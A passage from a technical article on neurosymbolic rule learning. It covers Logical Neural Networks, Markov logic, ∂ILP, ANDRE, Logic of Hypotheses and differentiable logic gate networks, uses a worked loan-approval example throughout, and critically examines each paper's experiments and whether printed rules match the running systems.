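Suppose an applicant has a stable income and the lender has no credit record for her. With both weights at 1.3, approve has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, so the lender needs the record before it can decide. If her income is unstable, the upper bound is 0 and the lender can refuse her without the record. If the second weight has drifted to 0.2, both bounds are 1 for the applicant with a stable income, so the system would approve her without anyone checking for a default.

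The network computes bounds in two passes. The upward pass goes from the atoms to the formulas, as in the examples above, and the downward pass works back from what is known about a formula to its atoms. Suppose the rule defines approve, and the lender refused an applicant with a stable income. Then 1.2 − 1.3 × recent_default can be at most 0, so recent_default is at least 0.92 and the system concludes that she defaulted. This conclusion could be wrong if the rule is incomplete, since a clerk may have refused her for some other reason.

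The two passes alternate until the bounds stop changing. New information can only tighten a bound, so the process can't oscillate. For rules without variables, Riegel and colleagues prove that the bounds get within any chosen distance of their final values in finite time, but the proof doesn't extend to rules with variables.

The downward pass is harder with a tailored activation function because its output is exactly 0 only if every input is 0. Simply inverting the function would imply that the refused applicant's income is unstable too, which contradicts her bank statements. To avoid this, Riegel and colleagues compute a second bound from the logic of AND and use the looser of the two.

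One variant of LNN has no weights and treats the bounds as limits on a probability. For atoms with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, it gives their conjunction the same range as before, 0.6 to 0.7. For complex formulas, the computed range can be wider than necessary, but if the starting probabilities are consistent, it always contains the true range.

### Training against contradiction

When a neuron's lower bound L exceeds its upper bound U, the difference measures the contradiction. LNN adds up max(0, L − U) over all neurons and includes the total in the loss, often alongside an ordinary prediction loss.

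This could detect the drifted loan rule. Suppose the lender enters a past refusal as a fact, so approve has an upper bound of 0 for an applicant with a stable income and a recent default. If the second weight is 0.2, the neuron computes a lower bound of 1. The contradiction is then 1, the largest possible. Training can reduce it by raising the weight or, if the designer has made the bounds on facts trainable, by loosening the recorded refusal. Riegel and colleagues recommend that designers leave the parameters of formulas added as requirements untrained, because training could otherwise disable the requirements.

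As with the unweighted Łukasiewicz AND, the gradient is zero where f cuts off the result. In some experiments, Riegel and colleagues kept the cut-off values but computed the gradient as if there were no cut-off. Even then, the weight on a fully true input gets no gradient, because the input's shortfall is zero. If an AND should be false even when all its inputs are true, training has to lower the bias instead.

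### What the experiments tested

Riegel and colleagues ran three sets of experiments. The first used "smokers and friends", a standard problem with partial facts about which of eight people smoke, which have cancer and which are friends with each other. They began with five plausible rules, then added three that a Markov logic program had produced from the data. They counted 121 contradictions, 117 of them from two of the added rules.

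Training removed all the contradictions by adjusting the bounds on rules and facts. In some runs it also adjusted the weights inside the rules. The table gives the lower bounds for the six rules that training relaxed in the eight-rule runs. Their upper bounds all stayed at 95% or higher.

| Rule | Lower bound, weights trained (%) | Lower bound, weights fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is their own friend | 56 | 80 |
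| Friendship is mutual | 51 | 82 |
| Friends of smokers smoke | 65 | 66 |
| Smokers get cancer | 50 | 60 |
| Added rule with 51 contradictions | 73 | 70 |
| Added rule with 66 contradictions | 80 | 77 |

The contradictions disappeared partly because the rules are now weaker. A rule that is between 50% and 100% true constrains the system very little. Riegel and colleagues suggest that training the weights may reduce the loosening needed for the two high-conflict rules, and the bounds on those rules are three points higher. However, the other four rules ended up looser, two of them by more than 20 points. The trained weights all lay between 0.96 and 1, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about rules with clearly unequal weights. It also did not include a test on new people.

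The second experiment used the Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM), a synthetic database about a university, with 102,707 facts and 14 queries. LNN found every correct answer and no wrong ones, as did the commercial reasoner Stardog. The database systems Virtuoso and Blazegraph also gave no wrong answers, but found only 72% and 78% of the correct ones on average. The result is good evidence that the two passes can do ordinary logical reasoning on a fair amount of data, but the experiment didn't test training. In a related test, the researchers inserted incorrect rules and report that LNN used the resulting contradictions to locate those rules and reduce their influence.

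The third experiment used TPTP, a library of problems for theorem-proving programs. Riegel and colleagues started with 937 problems on common-sense reasoning and removed those that use functions or equality, which LNN did not support. Only 25 remained, and LNN proved all of them within seconds. The result shows that the method can prove theorems in general first-order logic, but the filter excluded 97% of the problems. Riegel and colleagues also report no times for established provers on the 25 that remained.

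None of the three experiments tested whether weights inside rules improve predictions on unseen cases, or whether people understand the weighted rules. Riegel and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

### What a complete proof system adds

Fagin, Riegel and Gray (2020) gave this kind of reasoning a firmer mathematical basis in a follow-up paper, *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics*. They presented a proof system for a broad class of logics with truth values from 0 to 1, and proved that it is sound (everything it proves follows from the premises) and complete (it can prove everything that follows from them). The system has one axiom, which states that truth values lie between 0 and 1, and six rules of inference. They then extended it to formulas with weights.

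Separate bounds on each atom are too weak for such a system. Suppose "a OR b" has a truth value of exactly 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic, so that a and b add up to 0.5. The best separate bounds are 0 to 0.5 for each, but these also allow both to be 0.1, which gives the OR a value of only 0.2. Fagin and colleagues proved that no finite combination of statements about a alone and b alone can express the condition. Their system uses statements about several formulas at once, such as "the pair (a, b) is one of the pairs that add up to 0.5".

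The completeness result therefore applies to this richer system. It doesn't show that LNN's two passes, which keep separate bounds for each formula, find everything that follows from the rules.

Fagin and colleagues also wrote a program that uses linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to decide whether one set of statements implies another in Łukasiewicz or Gödel logic. The weighted AND is linear too, except where f cuts it off, so an auditor could in principle use a similar program to check whether anyone with a recent default can be approved. For the drifted neuron, the correct answer would be yes. Soundness guarantees that the reasoning fits the numbers in the network, but those numbers may no longer fit the printed rule.

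### Weights on whole rules

Markov logic, which is older than LNN, attaches one weight to each whole formula. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) introduced this approach to soften logical rules. Breaking a rule makes a world less probable, rather than impossible as in ordinary logic, and a higher weight makes it less probable still. To score a world, the method multiplies each formula's weight by the number of cases in which the formula holds, adds up the results, and raises e to that total. The world's probability is its score divided by the sum of all worlds' scores.

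Suppose there is one applicant and one rule, "IF recent_default THEN NOT approve", with a weight of 0.9. Three of the four possible worlds satisfy the rule, and each has a score of e^0.9, or about 2.46. The world with both a default and an approval has a score of 1. If the applicant defaulted, the probability of refusal is therefore 2.46/3.46, or about 0.71. As the weight grows, this probability approaches 1 and the rule becomes strict.

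The weight is thus the logarithm of the odds between a world where the formula is true and one where it is false, other things being equal. Richardson and Domingos warn that other things usually can't be kept equal, because formulas share atoms. For example, adding the rule "IF stable_income THEN approve" with a weight of 1.5 creates a conflict between the two rules for an applicant with a stable income and a default. The probability of refusal falls to 0.35, even though the first rule still has a weight of 0.9.

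The effect of a weight also depends on how many cases a formula covers. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (2021) gives the example of a formula with two variables, where the weight counts once for every pair of objects that satisfies the formula. Suppose the lender has a rule with a weight of 0.9 that an applicant whose guarantor has defaulted should be refused. If this is the only rule, the probability of refusal is 0.71 with one such guarantor and 0.94 with three.

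Training in Markov logic changes how much breaking a rule matters but never what counts as breaking it, which is an advantage for readers. However, the decision depends on all the weights together, and computing it exactly is infeasible except in very small domains, so Richardson and Domingos estimate probabilities by sampling. In LNN, inference is deterministic and an auditor can work out the effect of a weight from a single neuron, but that weight can change what the connective computes.

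### Reading a weight of 0.9

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) describes a weight as the strength of a constraint, and Riegel and colleagues describe theirs as the importance of an input. A reader can't predict from either description what will happen to an applicant. The table compares settings that apply a weight of 0.9 to the default, for an applicant with a stable income and a definite recent default.

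| Setting | Result for approve |
|---|---|
| LNN, β = 1 | truth value 0.1 |
| LNN, β = 1.2 | truth value 0.3 |
| LNN, β = 1.5 | truth value 0.6 |
| LNN, β = 1.9 | truth value 1 |
| LNN, tailored function with α = 0.9, weight 1 on income | truth value 0.1 |
| LNN, tailored function with α = 0.9, weight 3 on income | truth value 0.72 |
| Markov logic, no other rule | probability 0.29 |
| Markov logic, plus "IF stable_income THEN approve" at 1.5 | probability 0.65 |

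In the basic LNN formula, a weight of 0.9 means that changing the atom from fully true to fully false lowers the total by 0.9 before the cut-off. The reader also needs the bias to tell whether that changes the decision. Riegel and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting α and β as one drawback of the constrained design. If the lender says that a two-atom AND meets the constraints at α = 0.9 but one of its weights is 0.9, the claim is wrong, because every weight in such a neuron must be at least 1.14.

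Whole-number weights are easier to put into words. With the bias at 1, a weight of 3 in an LNN has the same effect as writing the atom three times in the unweighted rule. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks with weights of only 1 and −1, where a suitable bias makes each neuron exactly an AND or an OR. But *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) notes that trained networks rarely have whole-number weights unless the designer imposes them. Fractional weights require multiplying a truth value by a constant, an operation that Łukasiewicz logic lacks.

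A lender could make a low weight visible by moving it into the predicate, much as Nauck proposed for fuzzy rules. With β = 1, a weight of 0.2 on NOT recent_default gives the same result as an unweighted AND whose second input is 0.8 + 0.2 × (NOT recent_default). That input never falls below 0.8, even for an applicant who has certainly defaulted. If the lender printed the rule in that form, an auditor could see that a recent default has little effect on the result.

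## Learning which rules to use

Selection weights, which set how strongly a system favours each candidate rule, let training change the written rules themselves. Evans and Grefenstette (2017) described the best-known such system, differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*.

Inductive logic programming is the older task of finding rules from examples. The learner receives background facts and positive and negative examples, and looks for rules that derive every positive example from the facts and none of the negative ones. Because the requirement is strict, a single mislabelled example stops a classical program from finding the intended rules. ∂ILP minimises a loss instead, so it can accept a few errors.

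### From a template to a list of candidates

Evans and Grefenstette explain the method with two unnamed relations, which could stand for "parent" and "ancestor". In the facts, Ann is a parent of Bob, Bob of Carol, and Carol of Dan. The positive examples are the six true ancestor pairs, and the negative examples are the other ten possible pairs.

The designer writes a template that describes the shape of the rules without giving their content. Here it asks for two rules about ancestor(x, y). The first may use only x, y and the given predicate parent. The second may introduce one new variable, z, and may use ancestor itself, which makes recursion possible. The program then lists every rule that fits, leaving out duplicates and rules that use their own conclusion as a condition. This gives 8 candidates for the first rule and 58 for the second, including the two correct ones:

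- ancestor(x, y) IF parent(x, y) AND parent(x, y)
- ancestor(x, y) IF parent(x, z) AND ancestor(z, y)

The first rule repeats its atom because every body in ∂ILP has exactly two atoms.

∂ILP chooses the two rules as a pair. It gives each of the 8 × 58 = 464 pairs a trainable score, and a softmax turns the scores into selection weights that add up to 1. A pair with score w gets the weight e^w divided by the sum of the exponentials of all 464 scores.

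### Reasoning with every candidate at once

Classical forward chaining applies the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. ∂ILP does the same with truth values, for a number of steps T that the designer sets. Each step has four parts:

1. Apply every candidate to the current truth values. The system multiplies the values of the two atoms in the body. If several choices of z satisfy the body, it keeps the highest product.
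2. For each pair of candidates, keep the higher of their two results.
3. Average the results over all pairs, using the selection weights.
4. Combine the average b with the atom's old value a, using the product's OR, a + b − ab.

Suppose the correct pair has a selection weight of 0.8 and the other pairs derive nothing.

| Step | Ann is an ancestor of Bob | of Carol | of Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
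| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The system needs three steps to connect Ann to Dan, so with T = 2 it could not learn that example. The values also rise whenever the system derives the same conclusion again, even though it has no new evidence.

Every operation from the scores to the final truth values has a derivative almost everywhere. The program generates the candidates once, before training, so that step needs no derivative.

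### One gradient step

∂ILP does not allow NOT in its rules, so a lender would have to supply no_recent_default as a predicate of its own. Suppose there are only two candidates and T = 1:

- Strict: approve(x) IF stable_income(x) AND no_recent_default(x)
- Lax: approve(x) IF stable_income(x)

Both scores start at 0, so each rule has a selection weight of 0.5. The training example is an applicant with a stable income and a recent default who failed to repay, so the correct output is 0. The strict rule gives 0 and the lax rule gives 1, so the system outputs 0.5. The cross-entropy loss is −ln(1 − 0.5), or about 0.69.

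For a rule with selection weight s and conclusion c, the derivative of the system's answer a with respect to the rule's score is s(c − a). This is 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25 for the strict rule and 0.25 for the lax one. The derivative of the loss with respect to the answer is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two scores are −0.5 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent moves the scores to 0.25 and −0.25.

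| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Selection weight, strict rule | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Selection weight, lax rule | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Answer for this applicant | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.47 |

After ten such steps, the lax rule's selection weight is 0.09. To print a program, ∂ILP keeps every rule with a weight above 0.1, a cut-off that Evans and Grefenstette call arbitrary. At this point it would print only the strict rule.

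The printed program can differ from the system that runs. If training stops with weights of 0.85 and 0.15, both rules are printed. Together they approve everyone with a stable income, although the running system gives this applicant only 0.15. When T is large, the printed program can also omit a rule that strongly affects the result. With T = 10, an omitted rule with a weight of 0.09 can by itself raise a conclusion to 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.61. On clean data, neither problem arose unless training got stuck, because all the weight ended up on definite rules. An auditor couldn't assume the same of a system trained on real repayments.

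### What ∂ILP learned

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks about arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs, and it found a correct program for each. Metagol, a leading classical system, solved 17 and entered infinite loops on the other three. The two systems need different kinds of template, so the researchers warn against comparing them directly.

The researchers ran each task 200 times from random starting scores and counted the runs that gave correct answers on unseen data. A task counts as solved here if at least one run succeeded. ∂ILP succeeded in every run on 11 tasks. The table shows the other nine, with the results for other versions of AND.

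| Task | Product (%) | Gödel (%) | Łukasiewicz (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 96.5 | 61.0 | 0 |
| Node with two children | 95.0 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Graph colouring | 94.5 | 81.0 | 2.5 |
| Length of a list | 92.5 | 59.0 | 6.0 |
| Uncle | 70.0 | 60.5 | 0 |
| Node next to a red node | 50.5 | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| Even number, by adding two | 48.5 | 28.0 | 6.0 |
| Buzz (divisible by 5) | 14.0 | 35.0 | 3.5 |
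| Fizz (divisible by 3) | 10.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The product did best on every task in the table except Buzz. Łukasiewicz never succeeded on five of the 20 tasks, which is consistent with its large region without a gradient. The paper's text gives a success rate of 30% for Buzz, about twice the figure in its table.

Fizz shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. ∂ILP saw only the numbers 0 to 6, but its program is correct for every whole number:

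- fizz(x) IF zero(x)
- fizz(x) IF fizz(y) AND pred1(y, x)
- pred1(x, y) IF succ(x, z) AND pred2(z, y)
- pred2(x, y) IF succ(x, z) AND succ(z, y)

Here succ(x, y) means that y is the next number after x. The system invented the other two predicates during training. A reader can work out that pred2 adds two and pred1 adds three, though their names don't describe this. But nine runs in ten failed to find a correct program because gradient descent settled in a local minimum, where every small change to the scores increases the loss.

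Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the system perhaps 100 times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. If each run has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 100 will almost certainly succeed. They argue that choosing by training loss is safe because ∂ILP can express only general rules and so cannot memorise examples. This argument is convincing for clean arithmetic, but with noisy data a wrong rule might fit the training examples better than the right one.

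To test tolerance to errors, the researchers moved a fraction of the examples to the wrong group before training and kept them there throughout. They measured mean squared error on the test data, where always answering 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Task | 10% mislabelled | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected edge | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Less than | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
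| Predecessor | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 |
| Connectedness | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| Son | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 |

Performance declines gradually instead of collapsing at the first error. But all six are easy tasks that ∂ILP always solves on clean data, so the test does not show how noise affects a task like Fizz.

∂ILP can also take uncertain inputs from a neural network. The researchers connected it to a pretrained, frozen digit classifier. In one task, the system received two images of digits, and its only training signal was whether the left digit was smaller. It still learned the relation when 70% of the possible digit pairs never appeared in training. An ordinary neural network did steadily worse as more pairs were missing.

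When the researchers instead let training adjust the final layer that turns images into digits, the system learned to read each digit n as 9 − n on the predecessor task, so an image of 0 became 9 and an image of 1 became 8. Because this reversed the order of the digits, the system used "next number" where a person would expect "previous number". Its answers were right, but its printed rule was wrong for anyone who took the digits at face value. This is an early example of a reasoning shortcut.

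### What the pairs cost

To keep the list of candidates manageable, each rule body has two atoms and each learned predicate has at most two rules. In principle, neither restriction excludes any program, because invented predicates can hold the extra atoms or rules. For example, a loan rule with three conditions becomes "approve IF stable_income AND pred1" and "pred1 IF no_recent_default AND employed". The reader then has to follow an extra predicate with no meaningful name.

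∂ILP also limits predicates to at most two objects. "Ann guaranteed Bob's loan from this bank" relates three, so it can't be written as one atom. The system stores a truth value for each atom under each pair of candidates, and with 100 objects, a two-place predicate has 10,000 atoms while a three-place predicate has a million.

Memory is the main obstacle even for two-place predicates. The largest part of it grows roughly as 3 × (number of atoms) × (number of objects) × (number of pairs). The ancestor example, with 4 people and 464 pairs, needs about 280,000 stored numbers in all. With 100 people it would need 2.8 billion, or about 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. With 1,000 people, a small number for a lender, it would need about 11 terabytes. Evans and Grefenstette therefore did not try the larger standard data sets.

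Weighting each rule separately would need only 8 + 58 = 66 selection weights, instead of 464 for pairs of rules. The researchers tried this first, but training got stuck in local minima on the harder tasks. When two rules for the same predicate are weighted separately, their values have to be merged by taking the higher one, which discards information from the other. Weighting pairs avoids this but uses more memory.

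The researchers consider the need for templates the main weakness of systems like theirs. They tried generating templates automatically, starting with the simplest, and running them on a large cluster of machines. This removed the need for a hand-written template but took a huge amount of computation.

### Filling in blanks and following chains

Neural theorem provers, which Rocktäschel and Riedel introduced in 2016, work backwards from a goal to the facts that would prove it. They still use templates, but with blanks in place of predicates, such as "#1(x, z) IF #2(x, y) AND #2(y, z)". Each blank and each predicate has a trainable list of numbers, called a vector, and a blank matches a predicate more strongly the closer their vectors are, so the system never lists every candidate rule. To get a definite rule, a reader has to replace each blank with the predicate whose vector is nearest, and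 even that vector may not be very close.

Neural LP, by Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), does not use the templates. It stores each relation as a table of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for every object. Multiplying the "mother" table by the "father" table follows one relation and then the other. Selection weights determine which relation to follow at each step, so the system learns rules that are chains of relations.

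These weights apply to individual steps, not whole rules, which limits what one chain can express. Suppose both steps give 0.5 to "mother" and 0.5 to "father". Each of the four combinations gets a weight of 0.25. The system can't give weight to both "mother's mother" and "father's father" without also giving weight to the two mixed rules.

### ANDRE: in, negated or out

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) builds each rule atom by atom during training, instead of choosing from a list of candidate rules. In each rule, every available atom can appear as it is, appear with a NOT, or be absent. A softmax gives these three options selection weights p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the atom's truth value is b, the system combines p₁b, p₂(1 − b) and p₃ with the OR of product logic. An absent atom contributes 1, which leaves the rule's AND unchanged.

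Ten atoms allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules, but ANDRE uses only 30 scores per rule. It combines the atoms with a sharp softmin, a smooth approximation to the minimum, and passes the result through a steep logistic function. It combines the rules with the corresponding smooth approximation to the maximum.

Suppose a loan rule includes stable_income with certainty, and recent_default has weights of 0.1 for appearing, 0.7 for appearing with NOT and 0.2 for being absent. For an applicant with a stable income and no recent default, the default atom contributes 1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 − 0.2) = 0.76. With a recent default, it contributes 1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.2) = 0.28. After the softmin and the logistic function, the rule's value is about 0.93 without a default and 0.10 with one, so the running system clearly refuses applicants with recent defaults.

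The printed rule may not mention defaults, however. ANDRE prints an option only if the entropy of the three weights is within a limit, which is 0.4 as standard. Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread, and is 0 when one option has all of it. The weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.80, so ANDRE treats the atom as absent and prints "approve IF stable_income". An auditor would conclude that the lender ignores defaults. Training penalizes entropy to make such cases rare, but Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can matter in borderline cases.

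Other penalties keep the rules well formed and distinct. One requires each variable in the head to appear in the body. Another discourages new variables that appear only once, because they connect nothing. A third discourages the rules from becoming too similar. The system strengthens the grammatical penalties gradually, because enforcing them strictly early on would stop training from exploring different rules.

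ANDRE does not need rule templates, but the designer still lists the variables and atoms that a rule may contain for each task. For "predecessor", the list has only one atom, successor(x₂, x₁), and the correct rule consists of that atom. For "grandparent", the list has six atoms for the "mother" and "father" relations between three people.

Sharifi and colleagues report 100% accuracy on ten classical tasks. In their comparison, DFORL, a differentiable rule learner by Gao and colleagues, also reached 100%, while Neural LP fully solved three tasks, partly solved four and failed on three. They also list ∂ILP as failing completely on "even", although Evans and Grefenstette report that it solved one version of that task in every run and another in about half. A different set-up may explain this, but the baselines need checking.

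Some of the printed rules also need checking. One rule for "son" reads "son(x, y) IF father(y, x)", which makes every daughter a son. The background facts include sisters, so the rule is false on the task's own data. The rule for "less than" has its arguments reversed, at least under the paper's definition of "successor". These may be misprints, since the reported accuracy is perfect. Either way, a reader can spot such errors easily, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network.

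On larger collections of facts, the systems had to rank possible answers to a query. Their score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a perfect system scores 1. The collections include Nations, which covers relations between 14 countries, and UMLS, which covers 135 medical concepts. The theorem prover tested is a variant called NTPλ.

| Measure | NTPλ | Neural LP | DFORL | ANDRE |
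|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations: mean reciprocal rank | 0.418 | 0.565 | 0.789 | 0.831 |
| UMLS: mean reciprocal rank | 0.301 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.772 |
| UMLS: right answer in first place (%) | 30.0 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 69.3 |

For such data, ANDRE first turns the facts into a table. Each row gives the truth values of the listed atoms for one choice of objects. For UMLS, 5,598 facts become about 716,000 training rows. A table this size fits on one graphics card, and ANDRE can train on it in batches.

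A system can be accurate without having found the right rules, so Sharifi and colleagues also generated data from rules they knew. The inputs were random truth values between 0 and 1. On clean labels, ANDRE's average accuracy was 90% to 94%, compared with 70% to 85% for DFORL. When 5% to 45% of the labels were flipped, ANDRE's average fell to 71% to 75%, compared with 48% to 61% for DFORL. Across these noisy settings, ANDRE recovered 9 of the 14 true rules, so in the other 5 cases a reader would not have seen the rule that produced the data.

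This test favours ANDRE. In their worked example of labelling, Sharifi and colleagues round each atom's probability at 0.5 and then apply Boolean logic. The minimum agrees exactly with that procedure, but the product does not. This probably explains part of the drop in accuracy, from 92% to 76%, when they replaced ANDRE's operators with product versions. The product might have done better if the labels had come from real events with those probabilities.

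### Whether a correct setting exists, and whether training finds it

A system can fail to learn a rule because no setting of its parameters expresses it, or because training does not find the right setting. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) separates the two problems. It presents a smooth version of forward chaining that can express any set of rules that do not use NOT, however long their bodies are. The rules have no variables, so an atom is a fixed statement such as "this applicant has a stable income".

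The system adds up the truth values of the k atoms in a rule's body and compares the sum with k − ½, using a steep logistic function. With two atoms, the result is 0.993 if both are true and 0.007 if one is false. Truth values can only rise from step to step.

Mejri gives a formula that turns any such set of rules into parameter values, and proves that the system then draws exactly the right conclusions, counting values above 0.5 as true. The guarantee holds only for a limited number of steps, because a logistic function never outputs exactly 0 and the values of false statements slowly rise. If the system ran forever, it would eventually count every statement as true. When no more than ten rules share a conclusion, the guarantee lasts for at least 360,000 steps, and Mejri's tests needed no more than 32.

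Mejri tested the formula on four sets of rules, the largest with 504 atoms and 648 rules. The system made no errors in 2,000 cases. These tests don't measure learning, because he calculated the parameters from the known rules.

When Mejri trained the same system with gradient descent, the parameters ended up far from those in the formula and did not correspond to the rule bodies. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs could still be substantial. Mejri suggests that training had spread the system's knowledge over many parameters, as it does in ordinary neural networks. If he is right, a system with a slot for each rule can learn to give good answers without the slots containing anything a person could read as a rule.

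### Fixing part of a rule

∂ILP and ANDRE learn whole rules, while Logic Tensor Networks keep every rule as written. *Logic of Hypotheses*, by Bizzaro and Daniele, covers the ground between them with a choice operator, which selects one formula from a list. A lender could write:

approve(x) IF CHOOSE(stable_income(x), guarantor(x), deposit(x)) AND NOT recent_default(x)

Training decides which of the three conditions to use, but it can't remove the condition about defaults. An author can put a choice anywhere in a formula, including inside another choice, so the same language can express fully written rules, rules learned almost entirely from data, and anything in between.

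With Gödel operators, the lender's system can compute the choice by joining each option to its selection value with AND, then joining the results with OR. Suppose the selection values are 0.3 for stable_income, 0.8 for guarantor and 0.2 for deposit. An applicant who has only a guarantor scores max(min(0.3, 0), min(0.8, 1), min(0.2, 0)) = 0.8. If she has no recent default, the value of the whole condition is also 0.8 and the lender approves her.

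Bizzaro and Daniele use the variant of the Gödel trick that leaves exactly one selection value above 0.5. Rounding values before taking their minimum or maximum gives the same result as rounding afterwards. The printed formula, which has "guarantor" in place of the choice, therefore gives the same decision as the soft one in every case except ties at exactly 0.5. This avoids the problems with ∂ILP's cut-off and ANDRE's entropy limit. Bizzaro and Daniele tested such models on tabular data and on reading tic-tac-toe boards from images.

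An auditor can also rely on the fixed part before training starts. If recent_default comes from credit records, then anyone with a default scores min(anything, 0) = 0. This holds for every setting of the selection values, so retraining the system won't change it. In ∂ILP, an auditor would have to inspect the selected rules after each round of training.

Restrictions also reduce the number of rules to search. With ten atoms, the ANDRE approach has 59,049 possible rules, while the lender's formula leaves three. With fewer candidates, gradient descent is less likely to go wrong, and fewer wrong rules happen to fit the data. The result is also easier to read, because every possible rule has the same form and an auditor can examine all three in advance.

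The drawback is that the right rule may not be among the candidates. Suppose recent_default is missing from the list of atoms. Of every hundred applicants with a stable income, ninety repay and ten, all with recent defaults, do not. The best rule available is "approve IF stable_income". A system that tolerates mislabelled examples will treat the ten as noise, and its printed rule will not show that an atom was missing. In ∂ILP with T = 1, if the other candidates reject these applicants, the rule's selection weight settles near 0.9 instead of 1. It would settle at the same value if the list were complete and a clerk had mislabelled one applicant in ten. An auditor would have to look at the ten cases to find out which had happened.

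## Learned logic gates and the return to true and false

∂ILP's cut-off and ANDRE's entropy limit can each produce a printed rule that disagrees with the running system. Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement most closely in logic gate networks, which learn circuits of AND, OR and similar gates. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to make image classifiers faster, not more readable. These networks are still a good test of whether the rule shown is the rule that runs, because training needs a soft network and the finished network is usually crisp.

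### Choosing one gate out of sixteen

Each unit in the network has two inputs. The program picks the wiring at random before training and never changes it, so training changes only what each unit does with its inputs. Two true-or-false inputs can occur in four combinations, and a gate outputs true or false for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR (true when exactly one input is true), the constants "true" and "false", and "A", which passes on the first input and ignores the second.

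Petersen and colleagues relax all 16 gates with product logic. XOR, for example, becomes a + b − 2ab. Each unit has a trainable score for each gate. A softmax, like the one ∂ILP uses for rules, turns the scores into selection weights, and the unit outputs the weighted average of the 16 results. After training, the designer rounds the network by keeping only the highest-weighted gate in each unit.

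To classify a picture, the network first converts the pixels to true or false by comparing them with thresholds. The units in the last layer are divided into groups, one for each class, and the network picks the class whose group has the most true outputs. With 1,000 output units and ten digits, each digit can score up to 100.

The crisp network needs only four bits of storage per gate, because a computer can regenerate the random wiring from a single starting number. It also runs very fast, because a processor can store one bit from each of 64 pictures in a 64-bit number and apply a gate to all 64 at once. The table compares gate networks, after rounding, with ordinary neural networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Times are in microseconds on one processor thread.

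| Task | System | Accuracy (%) | Size | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary network | 98.40 | 22.6 million parameters | 2,200 |
| MNIST | Gate network | 98.47 | 384,000 gates | 7 |
| MNIST | Small gate network | 97.69 | 48,000 gates | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network, 4 levels per colour | 50.79 | 12.6 million parameters | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gate network, 32 levels per colour | 62.14 | 5.12 million gates | 73 (estimate) |
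| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network, 256 levels per colour | 74.3 | 31.6 million parameters | 2,900 |

On MNIST, the gate network is as accurate as the ordinary one and about 300 times faster. On CIFAR-10, it is much less accurate than the best ordinary network in the table, although that network received more colour detail and more elaborate training.

Random wiring was one reason for the weak result, since it ignores which pixels are next to each other. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) replaced single gates with small trees of gates and applied the same tree at every position in the picture. In a tree of depth two, two gates each combine a pair of inputs, and a third combines their results. The network then joins neighbouring outputs with OR, relaxed as the maximum.

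Depth was also a problem. At the start of training, each gate in the original design shrinks the gradient to between a tenth and a fifth of its size, so less than 0.01% is left after six layers. The 2024 version starts every unit with about 90% of its weight on "A", which passes both the signal and the gradient through almost unchanged. Training then replaces "A" wherever another operation works better. This network reached 86.29% on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates, and the best earlier systems of similar accuracy were at least 29 times larger. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) note in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that such a network can process an image in under ten nanoseconds on a reconfigurable chip.

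In *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2025) built a version that reads a sentence word by word and tested it on English-to-German translation. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The soft network scored 5.00, between a simple recurrent neural network at 4.59 and a more advanced one at 5.41. Rounding lowered its score to 4.39, below both. All these scores are very low, so the experiment shows only that gates can handle sequences.

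### A mixture of gates is not a gate

Suppose a unit in a lender's network takes stable_income (a) and guarantor (b) as inputs, and training leaves half its weight on AND and half on OR. The output is ½ab + ½(a + b − ab), which simplifies to (a + b)/2, the average of the inputs. An applicant with only one of the two gets 0.5. No gate gives 0.5 for true-or-false inputs, so rounding the unit to a single gate changes the output for every such applicant.

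A unit with half its weight on "A" and half on "B" computes the same average. The two units behave identically for every applicant, but if a tiny imbalance in the weights breaks the ties, the first rounds to AND or OR and the second to stable_income or guarantor alone. This can happen because a unit's behaviour depends only on its outputs for the four combinations of true and false, and many different sets of 16 weights produce the same four outputs.

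Rüttgers and colleagues give an example where rounding picks the wrong gate even without a tie. A unit has weights of 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on OR. In the loan system, "A" could be stable_income and "B" guarantor.

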